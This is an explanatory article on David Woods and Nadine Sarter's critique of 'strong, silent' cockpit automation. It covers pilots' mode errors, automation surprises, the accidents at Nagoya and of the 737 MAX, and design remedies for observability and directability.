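# David Woods's critique of "strong, silent" automation and its coordination breakdowns with human operators

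## Cockpit automation in the 1980s and the idea of "strong, silent" machines

"Strong, silent" automation is a term from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. It describes a machine that has the authority to act on its own but gives its operator weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. David D. Woods of Ohio State University and Nadine Sarter developed the idea in the 1990s from studies of airline pilots. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) explained accidents in highly automated aircraft as coordination breakdowns between crew and automation, with the failure not wholly in either one. The aviation industry at the time tended to attribute such accidents either to pilot error or to engineers automating too much.

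### From flying to supervising

During the 1980s, manufacturers replaced many of the mechanical dials in airliner cockpits with electronic screens, and pilots began calling the new design the "glass cockpit". The Boeing 757 and 767 were early examples. The flight management system behind the screens was a bigger change. This set of computers and controls can guide an airliner along a planned route from shortly after takeoff until after landing.

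Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how crews use cockpit automation. For the long, predictable parts of a flight, pilots type a route with its altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit, and a map display draws the path. They switch on one function for lateral navigation and another for vertical navigation, and the computer works through the sequence of targets without further instruction. Closer to an airport, where air traffic controllers change headings and altitudes at short notice, pilots use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single heading, altitude, speed or rate of descent. The crew has to choose among many settings between full automation and hand flying, and keep track of the choice.

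Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, noted in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that accident rates had fallen as cockpit automation came in, and that cockpits that once needed three people now needed two. A 1989 article from the Flight Safety Foundation described the pilot's new role as that of a "systems manager". The pilot gave instructions, watched the results, and stepped in when something unexpected happened.

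### What a mode is

A mode is a setting of the automation that determines what it controls, towards which target, and how it interprets the operator's inputs. Sarter and Woods give an example from a glass cockpit of the time. Pilots used one display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and the active mode determined which of the two the number meant. "Two thousand five hundred feet" per minute and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken aloud, but they looked almost the same on the display. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, a path 2.5 degrees below the horizontal means losing about 620 feet per minute, a quarter of the 2,500 feet per minute that the similar-looking entry would command.

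A pilot commits a mode error by entering a number that is right for one mode while the system is in another. This can happen only when the pilot has lost track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

Pilots can also change modes by accident. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, reproduced a pilot's report of one such case in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). The crew was approaching Atlanta with the autopilot set to follow the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The captain turned a knob to prepare a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, and pushed it in slightly without noticing. On that aircraft, pushing the knob set the autopilot to hold the present heading, so it stopped following the beam and the aircraft began to drift to the right.

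A short label on the display changed, but neither pilot saw it. The steering bar stayed centred, but it now showed agreement with the heading instead of the beam. The map's scale was too large to show a small drift. The first officer discovered the problem only when the aircraft failed to start descending at the expected point, and by then a controller was calling to say that they were straying into the approach path of the parallel runway. Voluntary reports like this one show how a competent crew could get into trouble in an aircraft that was working properly, though not how often it happened.

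The flight management system could also change modes without direct instruction, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or to keep it within safe limits. Pilots had to keep track of these indirect mode changes too.

### What critics had said by 1990

Some of the criticism predated the glass cockpit. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, pointed out an irony in how designers try to remove the unreliable human. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody may have thought about supporting.

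Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand. The pilots were volunteers giving opinions, and the ratings don't show what surprised them. But these pilots had flown the 757 for more than a year, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for their answers.

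Wiener called part of the problem "clumsy automation". Dawes (2013), in a presentation on automation and human operators, quotes his complaint that some glass cockpits created bottlenecks during high workload, when pilots could least deal with them. Another report in Wiener's 1993 collection gives an example. A controller had told a crew to be at 27,000 feet by a certain point, and the two pilots disagreed about how to program the descent. The captain wanted to make the computer start down early by falsely entering that the anti-ice system would be on, while the first officer preferred to enter a false crossing point five miles short of the real one. While they argued and typed, the aircraft stayed level. They finally descended by simpler means, at 6,000 feet per minute, and crossed the point some 250 to 500 feet too high. Either pilot could have flown the descent without the computer, but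 working out how to instruct it used up the time.

Wiener also collected the questions pilots asked about their automation. According to Sarter and Woods, the three most common were "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" They added a fourth from their own research, "How in the world did we get into that mode?"

In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener reported that the equipment worked "as advertised" and with high reliability. But he worried that it reduced physical work while demanding more planning and monitoring, and that it opened the way to new and more serious errors. He and several colleagues compared simulator crews in a traditional DC-9 with crews in the MD-88, a glass-cockpit aircraft of the same family, and found no statistically significant difference in the severity of their errors. Wiener reported this result even though it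 went against his hypothesis. The comparison did not establish whether the errors differed in kind.

Norman objected to the word "overautomation" and argued that automation caused trouble because it gave people too little feedback. One of his cases was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. In another case, from 1987, an autopilot was quietly compensating for a fuel leak that had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The flight engineer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading, which led the captain to notice that the control wheel was turned to one side.

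Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have compensated, as the autopilot did, but would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the reason.

The autopilot physically moved the control wheel, so the information was in the cockpit all along, but Norman argued that nothing drew attention to it. When he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the report of the original incident.

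One of Norman's cases, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, complicates the comparison. The captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made nearly all the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. The crash supports Norman's point that missing feedback is dangerous even without automation, but it also shows that a human colleague can be a poor source of feedback. The talkative first officer in the thought experiment is therefore somewhat idealized. A few cases also cannot establish what share of automation accidents comes from poor feedback.

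Norman concluded that the automation was "not powerful enough". It could take over routine control, but it could neither handle every abnormality nor report its own difficulties as a crew member would. He argued that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. They had left out the feedback, he explained, because an autopilot can hold the aircraft level without reporting to anyone, and holding it level was their task. Norman conceded that he had no general remedy. A competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive rudder correction, but the next problem would involve some other system, and separate alarms for everything were already a nuisance.

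### People and machines as one system

Woods came to these questions from cognitive systems engineering, an approach he and Erik Hollnagel proposed in 1983. Its unit of study is the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that together do the mental work of a task, along with the displays, procedures and paper notes they use. Sarter and Woods reasoned that tools change how people think through a problem, and people adapt tools in ways the designers did not foresee, so testing the machine and the person separately will miss much of what matters. The Atlanta incident is easier to describe in these terms, because the knob worked as designed and the captain's intention was correct, but the combination of the two flew the aircraft off course.

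The critique was also part of a dispute over who was to blame for accidents. Accident analyses commonly found a breakdown in human performance in 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps, and some in the industry concluded that more of the pilot's work should be automated. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 talk on Airbus's view of human factors, which attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to "clear misuse of automation". They rejected that explanation, but they were equally unwilling to blame the designer instead. They argued that accidents have several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone.

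### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

The wording appears in the 1998 report, where Woods and Sarter summarize pilots' and instructors' descriptions of automation that was "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". They published a version of the report as a book chapter in 2000, with the phrase on page 329. The phrase may be older than 1998, and the idea certainly is, since in 1993 Sarter and Woods were already describing machines that carried out long sequences of actions on their own and had "opaque" indications.

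Automation is *strong* when it has the authority to act on its own, whether the operator or the designer granted that authority. A pilot who engages vertical navigation delegates the descent. The designer grants authority to the functions that override a pilot's input to keep the aircraft within safe limits, and the pilot may never have made a decision about them.

*Silent* means that the automation gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour, even if the data are available. At Atlanta the display showed the correct label throughout, and the China Airlines autopilot was moving the controls where the crew could see them. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) had made a similar point about glass cockpits, that crews can receive information from a display without understanding it. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes could always go unnoticed "unless you stare at it", which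 pilots do not have time to do during an approach.

Automation is *difficult to direct* when the operator cannot easily change what it does without taking over the whole task. Wiener's three questions are mostly about silence. The longer list in the 1998 report adds complaints about directing the machine, "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A training manager told the researchers that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". That is sensible advice, but pilots who follow it lose the machine's help when they need it most.

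Why should the three properties matter more in combination? Woods and Sarter give no formula, but a simple inequality captures much of their reasoning. Suppose the automation starts doing something the crew does not intend, and that after a time *T* the crew can no longer prevent harm. They need a time *d* to detect the problem and a further time *r* to redirect the automation or take over. They recover only if

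*d* + *r* < *T*.

Pilots who give every command themselves have a reason to watch for its effect. Strong automation can act without a fresh command, which removes that prompt, and if it is also silent, crews take longer to detect a problem. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discovered a misunderstanding from the behaviour of the aircraft, when it flew through a target altitude or past the point where it should have begun to descend, and seldom from the displays. By then, much of the time available to respond has gone. If the automation is also hard to direct, correcting the problem takes longer too. On the China Airlines flight, the autopilot masked the trouble until it could no longer contain it, which left the crew almost no time to respond.

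Woods and Sarter use the term "automation surprise" for the moment when the crew finds out. They judged surprises most likely when the automation acts without instructions immediately beforehand, the feedback is weak, and the operator has gaps in understanding how the machine works. Training can help with the last condition. Workload makes matters worse because, under what they call the escalation principle, the crew has more to monitor, work out and communicate as trouble grows. A clumsy interface adds its own demands at the same time, so *d* and *r* tend to be longest when *T* is short.

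Most coordination breakdowns end harmlessly because pilots compensate for the machine. Airlines wrote policies against using certain features, and instructors passed on workarounds and warnings ("be careful, it can burn you"). Accident records therefore contain only the few cases in which the compensation failed, which makes the argument harder to support. Woods and Sarter accepted that only future events would show whether such accidents were a growing part of aviation's risk. They looked for more direct evidence of the breakdowns in flight simulators, where they could watch crews use the automation.

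## What studies of pilots found in the 1990s, and how the findings were explained

### The Boeing 737-300 experiment

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300, a glass-cockpit aircraft, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the type for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew for about an hour in a part-task trainer, a fixed simulator with all the relevant instruments, while an instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control.

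Sarter and Woods designed the flight around difficulties that earlier surveys and observations of pilots in training had suggested. They staged some events, such as the failure of a radio signal. At quiet moments they also asked pilots what they would do in a given situation, or what they expected the automation to do next.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. On this aircraft, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers to takeoff thrust, and the levers won't reliably stay where the pilot puts them by hand until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again while the crew is trying to stop.

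Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the throttles back, applying reverse thrust and braking manually, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked outright about that step, three of the 16 realized that they had missed it, and two more were unsure and suggested holding the levers back "just in case". The other four pilots had given the right answer at once, though one of them thought the step was simply standard procedure and did not know why it mattered. By Sarter and Woods's count, 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Another three understood it but did not apply what they knew, a problem that psychologists call inert knowledge.

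The pilots were answering a question, and none of them actually aborted a takeoff. Some might have reacted correctly when they felt the levers move. But they would have been learning how the system worked while handling an emergency.

Later in the flight, as the aircraft descended through about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The glideslope pointer and the steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but at a normal rate of descent an aircraft at 3,000 feet is about four minutes from the ground. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way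 to alert pilots to a failure.

They also asked how pilots would get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three methods and seven knew none. Six expected to cancel the mode by pressing its button a second time, which does not work.

Most pilots did well on routine work. Fewer than six had any difficulty changing a route, building a holding pattern or setting up an approach. Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six newcomers entered new targets without engaging a mode to fly to them, nine times in all, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But the two groups differed greatly on only three other tasks. Experienced pilots were surprised by gaps in their own knowledge, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

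The experiment had no comparison aircraft or alternative display, so it could not measure how much of the difficulty came from the design. Sarter and Woods also chose situations likely to expose problems, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights. The rates still show that the gaps were common among qualified pilots.

A separate group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well pilots could detect a mode error they had not made themselves. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches by commanding a flight path angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly selected vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from the glideslope.

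### The Airbus A320 and errors of omission

The Airbus A320 gave its automation more autonomy than earlier glass cockpits had. Sarter and Woods first surveyed A320 pilots about automation surprises, publishing the results in 1997, and then observed pilots in a simulation of a complete flight. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they reported that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft. There also appeared to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggested that this was "possibly" because the systems were more autonomous and more tightly coupled. Their caution is appropriate because they were comparing the A320 with earlier findings from other aircraft.

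Psychologists first described mode errors in simpler machines such as word processors, where nothing goes wrong until the user types something. Sarter and Woods reasoned that an autonomous flight system can carry out a long sequence of actions after a single instruction, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can get into trouble by doing nothing. They called these failures to act errors of omission. Such errors are hard to catch because a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, and because the pilot has no action to check.

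Coupling makes the automation harder to predict, since a change to one function can alter another. Sarter and Woods's example was the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also triggered open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle, the automation maintains speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch, and any altitude limits programmed for the descent do not apply. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover the aircraft.

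This was an indirect mode change. The pilot gave an instruction about altitude, and the automation's logic turned it into a change in how the aircraft controlled its speed. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so had no reason to look for one on the display.

### How a small problem becomes an accident

Woods and Sarter attributed surprises to three conditions that reinforce one another: the automation acts without prompting, it gives weak feedback, and the pilot's mental model, or working idea of what the system will do in a given situation, has gaps.

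Pilots cannot watch every indicator constantly, so they look at a mode display when they expect it to change. If their mental model does not include an indirect mode change, they will not look for it, and a small new label is unlikely to attract their attention. Weak feedback then prevents them from learning that their model was wrong. They can fly for years using a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose the gap are rare. Sarter and Woods thought this could explain why pilots in the 737 experiment did worse than earlier surveys of pilots had suggested.

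Under the escalation principle, such gaps matter most when time is short. A pilot who has forgotten how to leave approach mode can look up the method during a quiet cruise, but not while turning away from another aircraft. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, later found a similar pattern in a simulator. The design of the feedback delayed pilots' detection of disturbances, which made the disturbances more severe. Pilots rarely diagnosed the cause, partly for lack of knowledge and partly for lack of time. Overall, they still completed the scenario successfully.

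When such a sequence ends badly, Woods and Sarter call it a "going sour" accident. The crew and automation turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one through a series of misjudgements, omissions and miscommunications. Woods and colleagues first described the pattern in hospital operating rooms.

Woods and Sarter proposed identifying these accidents by whether reviewers later ask why nobody put the available information together. This test is loose because reviewers who know the outcome can ask the same question about many accidents, including ones in which automation played little part.

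### The crash at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. According to Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer inadvertently activated the "go lever". This increased the thrust and put the flight guidance into go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away.

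According to David Learmount in *Flight International*, the crew then pulled the throttles back and later engaged the autopilot, which began to raise the nose as go-around mode required. The pilots pushed hard on the control column to lower the nose. That force would have disconnected the autopilot in every mode except go-around. European certification rules had required this exception because pilots might need go-around mode during an automatic landing in near-zero visibility, and regulators did not want them to interfere with it by accident.

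The pilots' push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail. Meanwhile, the autopilot was gradually moving the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of them, towards its nose-up limit. By the time the crew disconnected the autopilot, the elevators could no longer overcome the stabiliser. An automatic anti-stall function then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further, to 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), reported that seven of the 271 people on board survived.

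The accident fits much of Woods and Sarter's explanation. A slip that the crew could have corrected led to a disaster, the stabiliser moved without a command from the pilots, and the crew kept using a method that would have worked in any other mode. The role of feedback is less clear, because the cockpit did display the active mode. But the pilots did not trim the stabiliser back even after disconnecting the autopilot, which suggests they had not understood where it was.

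The Japanese investigators criticized the design of the flight-control computer system as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*. European regulators dropped the go-around exception in March 1996 as a direct result of the accident.

The Nagoya crash also prompted the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to review the interfaces between crews and automated cockpits (FAA 1996). Its team examined 24 accidents and serious incidents and, according to Learmount, concluded that they reflected problems in the whole aviation system rather than isolated human or machine errors. This conclusion was close to Woods and Sarter's position, but it was not independent support, since both had taken part in the project.

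### Pilot error and complacency

Many designers still mainly blamed pilots. When Woods and Sarter showed them evidence of coordination breakdowns, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" and was logical to people who understood it. There is a reasonable case for this view. At Nagoya the autopilot followed its certified logic, and the crew could have disconnected it much earlier. In the 737 experiment, experience greatly reduced one common error, so training evidently helps. Designers also pointed out that airlines had asked for many of the features, and Woods and Sarter accepted that some of these pressures were real.

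A commenter on FlightGlobal put more blame on inadequate training than on the pilots. But training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that needed more training time than the airlines had.

"Pilot error" is a weak explanation when most pilots make the same error. Sixteen of 20 qualified or nearly qualified pilots omitted the same step from the aborted takeoff. In a later article published by the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers who had studied a set of airline accidents for NASA judged that almost all experienced pilots would have been vulnerable to similar mistakes with the same information in the same circumstances. According to AeroSafety World (2008), Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40% of the mode changes shown on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one.

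The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed another explanation in 2010, that reliable automation leads people to trust it too much and monitor it too little. De Boer and Dekker summarize the process in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). As long as nothing contradicts the operator's trust, the potential for complacency grows, attention shifts away from the automation, and the operator loses awareness of the situation. Automation bias is the related tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence.

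Experiments support the basic idea. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. The volunteers were students, not airline pilots. When the computer gave false prompts, they made errors about 65% of the time, following the computer even though the flight instruments showed the correct information.

Complacency could also explain why pilots took so long to notice the lost glideslope. The 737 experiment cannot rule this out, because Sarter and Woods varied neither the display nor the pilots' trust in it. Complacency is a much weaker explanation for the pilots' wrong answers about the aborted takeoff. The researchers asked a direct question that required no monitoring, and a vigilant pilot who misunderstood the autothrottle would still have answered wrongly.

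Sometimes the two sides describe the same behaviour in different terms. Hemant Bhana's survey of US airline pilots, published in AeroSafety World (2010), classed a failure to notice the automation's mode after a distraction as "distraction complacency". Woods and Sarter would call it a loss of mode awareness and ask why the display did not draw the pilot's attention back. The choice of term matters because calling the failure complacency suggests changing the pilot's habits, while calling it lost mode awareness suggests changing the display.

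### Surprises in airline service

Simulator studies could not show how often surprises happened on ordinary flights, so for *Automation surprise* (2017), de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots reported about three surprises a year each, and fewer than 10% of these led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours. Woods and Sarter had likewise expected many breakdowns and few accidents.

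De Boer and Dekker then used the survey to compare the complacency model with one closer to Woods and Sarter's, in which surprise comes from a mismatch between what the crew expects and what it observes. They reasoned that if overtrust were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust in the automation, and an alarm or a colleague would usually have to reveal the problem. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed. Of those who said how they discovered the problem, 89% had noticed it themselves.

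This is weaker evidence against complacency than De Boer and Dekker suggest. A pilot can monitor too little and still be the first to notice when the aircraft does something odd. The survey relied on memory and volunteers, and people may be reluctant to describe themselves as complacent. It also could not count surprises that nobody noticed.

The pilots' explanations of their latest surprise are also hard to interpret. They could choose more than one cause, and by far the most common, chosen in 63% of cases, was "system malfunction". Because certified aircraft systems seldom fail, De Boer and Dekker took this mostly to mean that pilots had misunderstood a system that was working correctly. That interpretation is plausible, but it treats the most common answer as support for their preferred model, and they did not check the individual events.

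They also calculated their percentages from different totals. They reported that 38 pilots, or 12%, cited too much trust, but that is a share of all 315 answers. As a share of the 180 surprises, the total they used for malfunctions, it is 21%. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems came to 19%. If that figure is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

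The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, had earlier reviewed 50 cases in detail from a set of 480 incident and accident reports, as described in its *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). In nearly all 50, the crew either failed to understand the automation's behaviour or could not find a way to correct the problem with it. Switching to a different level of automation often made matters worse. The pilots did not get the aircraft back on its intended path in good time in any of the 50 cases.

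The reviewers had selected these cases because they involved mode awareness and the management of speed and altitude. The results therefore cannot show how common such problems were or how often crews recovered without difficulty, but they are more useful as evidence of what happens once a crew is in trouble. One root cause the reviewers identified was inadequate training and system knowledge. The other was that the automation was unexpectedly incompatible with the situations pilots met in normal duties. They also found that the most common automation policy among 16 airlines was for pilots to choose the level of automation that best suited the task, which pilots can do only if they already understand what the automation is doing.

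## Making automation visible and steerable, and what the 737 MAX crashes showed

To choose a suitable level of automation, pilots have to see what the machine is doing and be able to change it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, called these properties observability and directability, and argued that designers have to build in both from the beginning.

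### Seeing what the automation is doing

Woods and Sarter used observability to mean the mental work needed to get meaning from the available data. Data availability is a much lower standard that requires only that the data be present somewhere. The mode label that both pilots missed at Atlanta was available in this sense. A pilot who already suspects a mode change can confirm it on almost any display, but Woods and Sarter's test of observability was whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for.

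They set three criteria for new displays:

- **Transitions.** The display should draw attention to changes. A label that shows only the current mode leaves pilots to remember what it showed before.
- **The future.** It should show what the automation will do next, and when.
- **Patterns.** Pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate numbers.

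Their model was the moving map, which draws the planned route ahead of the aircraft, so a wrong turn is easy to see. They thought vertical navigation needed a similar picture of the descent, though this would be much harder to design because it has to combine position, altitude and time. They expected little from small changes to the mode labels or from telling pilots to watch the labels more closely.

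### The icing example

If ice builds up unevenly and one wing begins to lose lift, the autopilot compensates, as it did on the China Airlines 747, until it reaches its limit. The crew then has to take over just as the aircraft starts to roll. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

If an alarm sounds when the autopilot nears its limit, the time the crew has left depends on how fast the correction is growing as well as how large it is. Suppose an autopilot can apply 20 units of correction and the alarm is set at 15. If ice adds one unit a minute, the crew has five minutes to respond, but if it adds one unit a second, they have five seconds. Setting the alarm at 5 units would give them 15 seconds in the second case, but ordinary turbulence might then set it off repeatedly, so no single threshold suits both cases.

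Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that grew stronger in stages. It would show when the automation was struggling, approaching the end of its authority, or working against the pilot on the same control surface. They opposed a sound for every automatic trim movement, since crews would hear it constantly during normal flight. They also warned against adding a separate alarm for each new problem, because the alarms would compete for attention. They left open how to define an "extreme" correction in different circumstances, and expected designers to settle such questions by testing prototypes with crews.

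### Experiments on better feedback

Sarter and her colleagues tested feedback that did not require pilots to look directly at a label. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, compared three ways of announcing unexpected mode changes in a simulator: a visual cue, a vibration against the skin, and both. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster with the vibration, whether or not the visual cue accompanied it. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral Visual Feedback*, obtained similar results with visual cues at the edge of the pilot's field of view.

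These experiments support the claim that the form of feedback matters, because they varied the feedback, which the 737-300 study did not. But they measured only whether pilots noticed a change, and a pilot can feel a vibration without understanding why the mode changed or what the aircraft will do next.

Later research on "agent transparency" tested displays that show more of the automation's plans and reasoning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The results generally favoured transparency and were most promising when people supervised the automation or responded to its proposals. In those tasks, people understood the situation better and performed better without a higher mental workload. Results varied with the task and how well designers had integrated the information into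 the main display.

More feedback can also cause problems. Woods and Sarter list false alarms, voice alerts that talk too much, and warnings that distract crews from a more serious task. A persuasive explanation could also lead people to trust the automation too much and accept a wrong answer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this tendency, known as automation bias, can weaken a user's control over an AI system. A display therefore has to show what the automation is set to do and help operators judge when it is wrong.

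### Changing what the automation is doing

Operators who can see a mistake still need a practical way to correct it. The usual solution is to let them switch the automation off and take over. Woods and Sarter compared this to a partner who offers only "either you do it or I'll do it". Either the automation works without using what the operator knows about the situation, or the operator works without the automation's help. They reported that this arrangement had worked poorly in space operations and electronic troubleshooting as well as in aviation.

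They proposed partial redirection instead. An operator might specify one part of a solution in detail and leave the rest to the machine, or give only a general correction, such as a new priority. The crew who argued over which false entry would start their descent early had no such option. If they could have directly commanded an earlier descent, they could have kept the computer's help with the rest of the path.

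Partial redirection is difficult to design. Woods and Sarter acknowledged that the right kind of control depends on the operator's goals, the situation and the machine, and that designers would need many rounds of testing to find it. Each new option can also add to the complexity that causes mode errors.

### The case for less automation

An alternative remedy is to automate less. Engineers have long ranked automation by level, from full manual control, through systems that suggest actions, to systems that act without consulting anyone. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also tended to leave people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses were most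 likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

This is a serious alternative because it directly addresses the machine's authority. A system that only recommends an action cannot fly an aircraft off course while the crew is looking elsewhere. However, it is unclear how well the result carries over to professional work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the predicted trade-off in a nuclear plant simulator, although critics disputed how they measured operators' awareness of the situation.

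Johnson and Vera (2019) approach the problem through interdependence, the ways in which team members' tasks depend on one another. They compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet, where the notes are the same but the players also have to follow and adjust to each other. Similarly, two systems at the same level of automation can make very different demands on their operators, depending on what each side can observe and when it can ask for help. The level describes how the work is divided but leaves out most of what people need to coordinate it.

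The Boeing 737 MAX exposed another weakness of thinking in levels of automation. The function involved in both crashes worked only when the autopilot was off, so automation could still move the aircraft's controls after pilots had chosen to fly manually.

### How MCAS worked

Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to Key.Aero.

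Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, explains the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, in its report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they affected its handling at a high angle of attack, when the nose is high relative to the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added MCAS to make the controls feel right near a stall. It also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the older model that pilots would not need new simulator training.

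When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface also involved in the Nagoya crash. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down in response to this false reading.

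Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. At the normal rate that KNKT gives, 0.81 degrees in three seconds, a full movement takes a little over nine seconds.

Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement before the next one began.

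A small sum shows why partial corrections were dangerous. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees each time and the pilot restores only *p* degrees, then after *n* cycles the aircraft is out of trim by

*n* × (*m* − *p*).

If each MCAS movement is 2.5 degrees and each correction is 2 degrees, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim after five cycles, as much as after one full MCAS movement with no correction. The actual movements varied with speed and sensor readings, but the error accumulated in the same way.

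Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On other 737s, doing so interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling up. As at Nagoya, pilots had good reason to expect their response to work, but it did not.

### What the Lion Air crew could see

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. They had evidence that something was moving the stabiliser, because a large trim wheel beside each pilot turns whenever the stabiliser moves. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise a fault from the turning wheel and the change in flight path.

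But the wheel also turned during normal flight, because an older function called speed trim moves the stabiliser automatically, most often during takeoff and climb. The aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the accident, and the captain reported afterwards that speed trim was "running to the wrong direction". KNKT concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS might well mistake it for speed trim.

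The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crew had to interpret several effects of one fault without any indication of which system was pushing the nose down.

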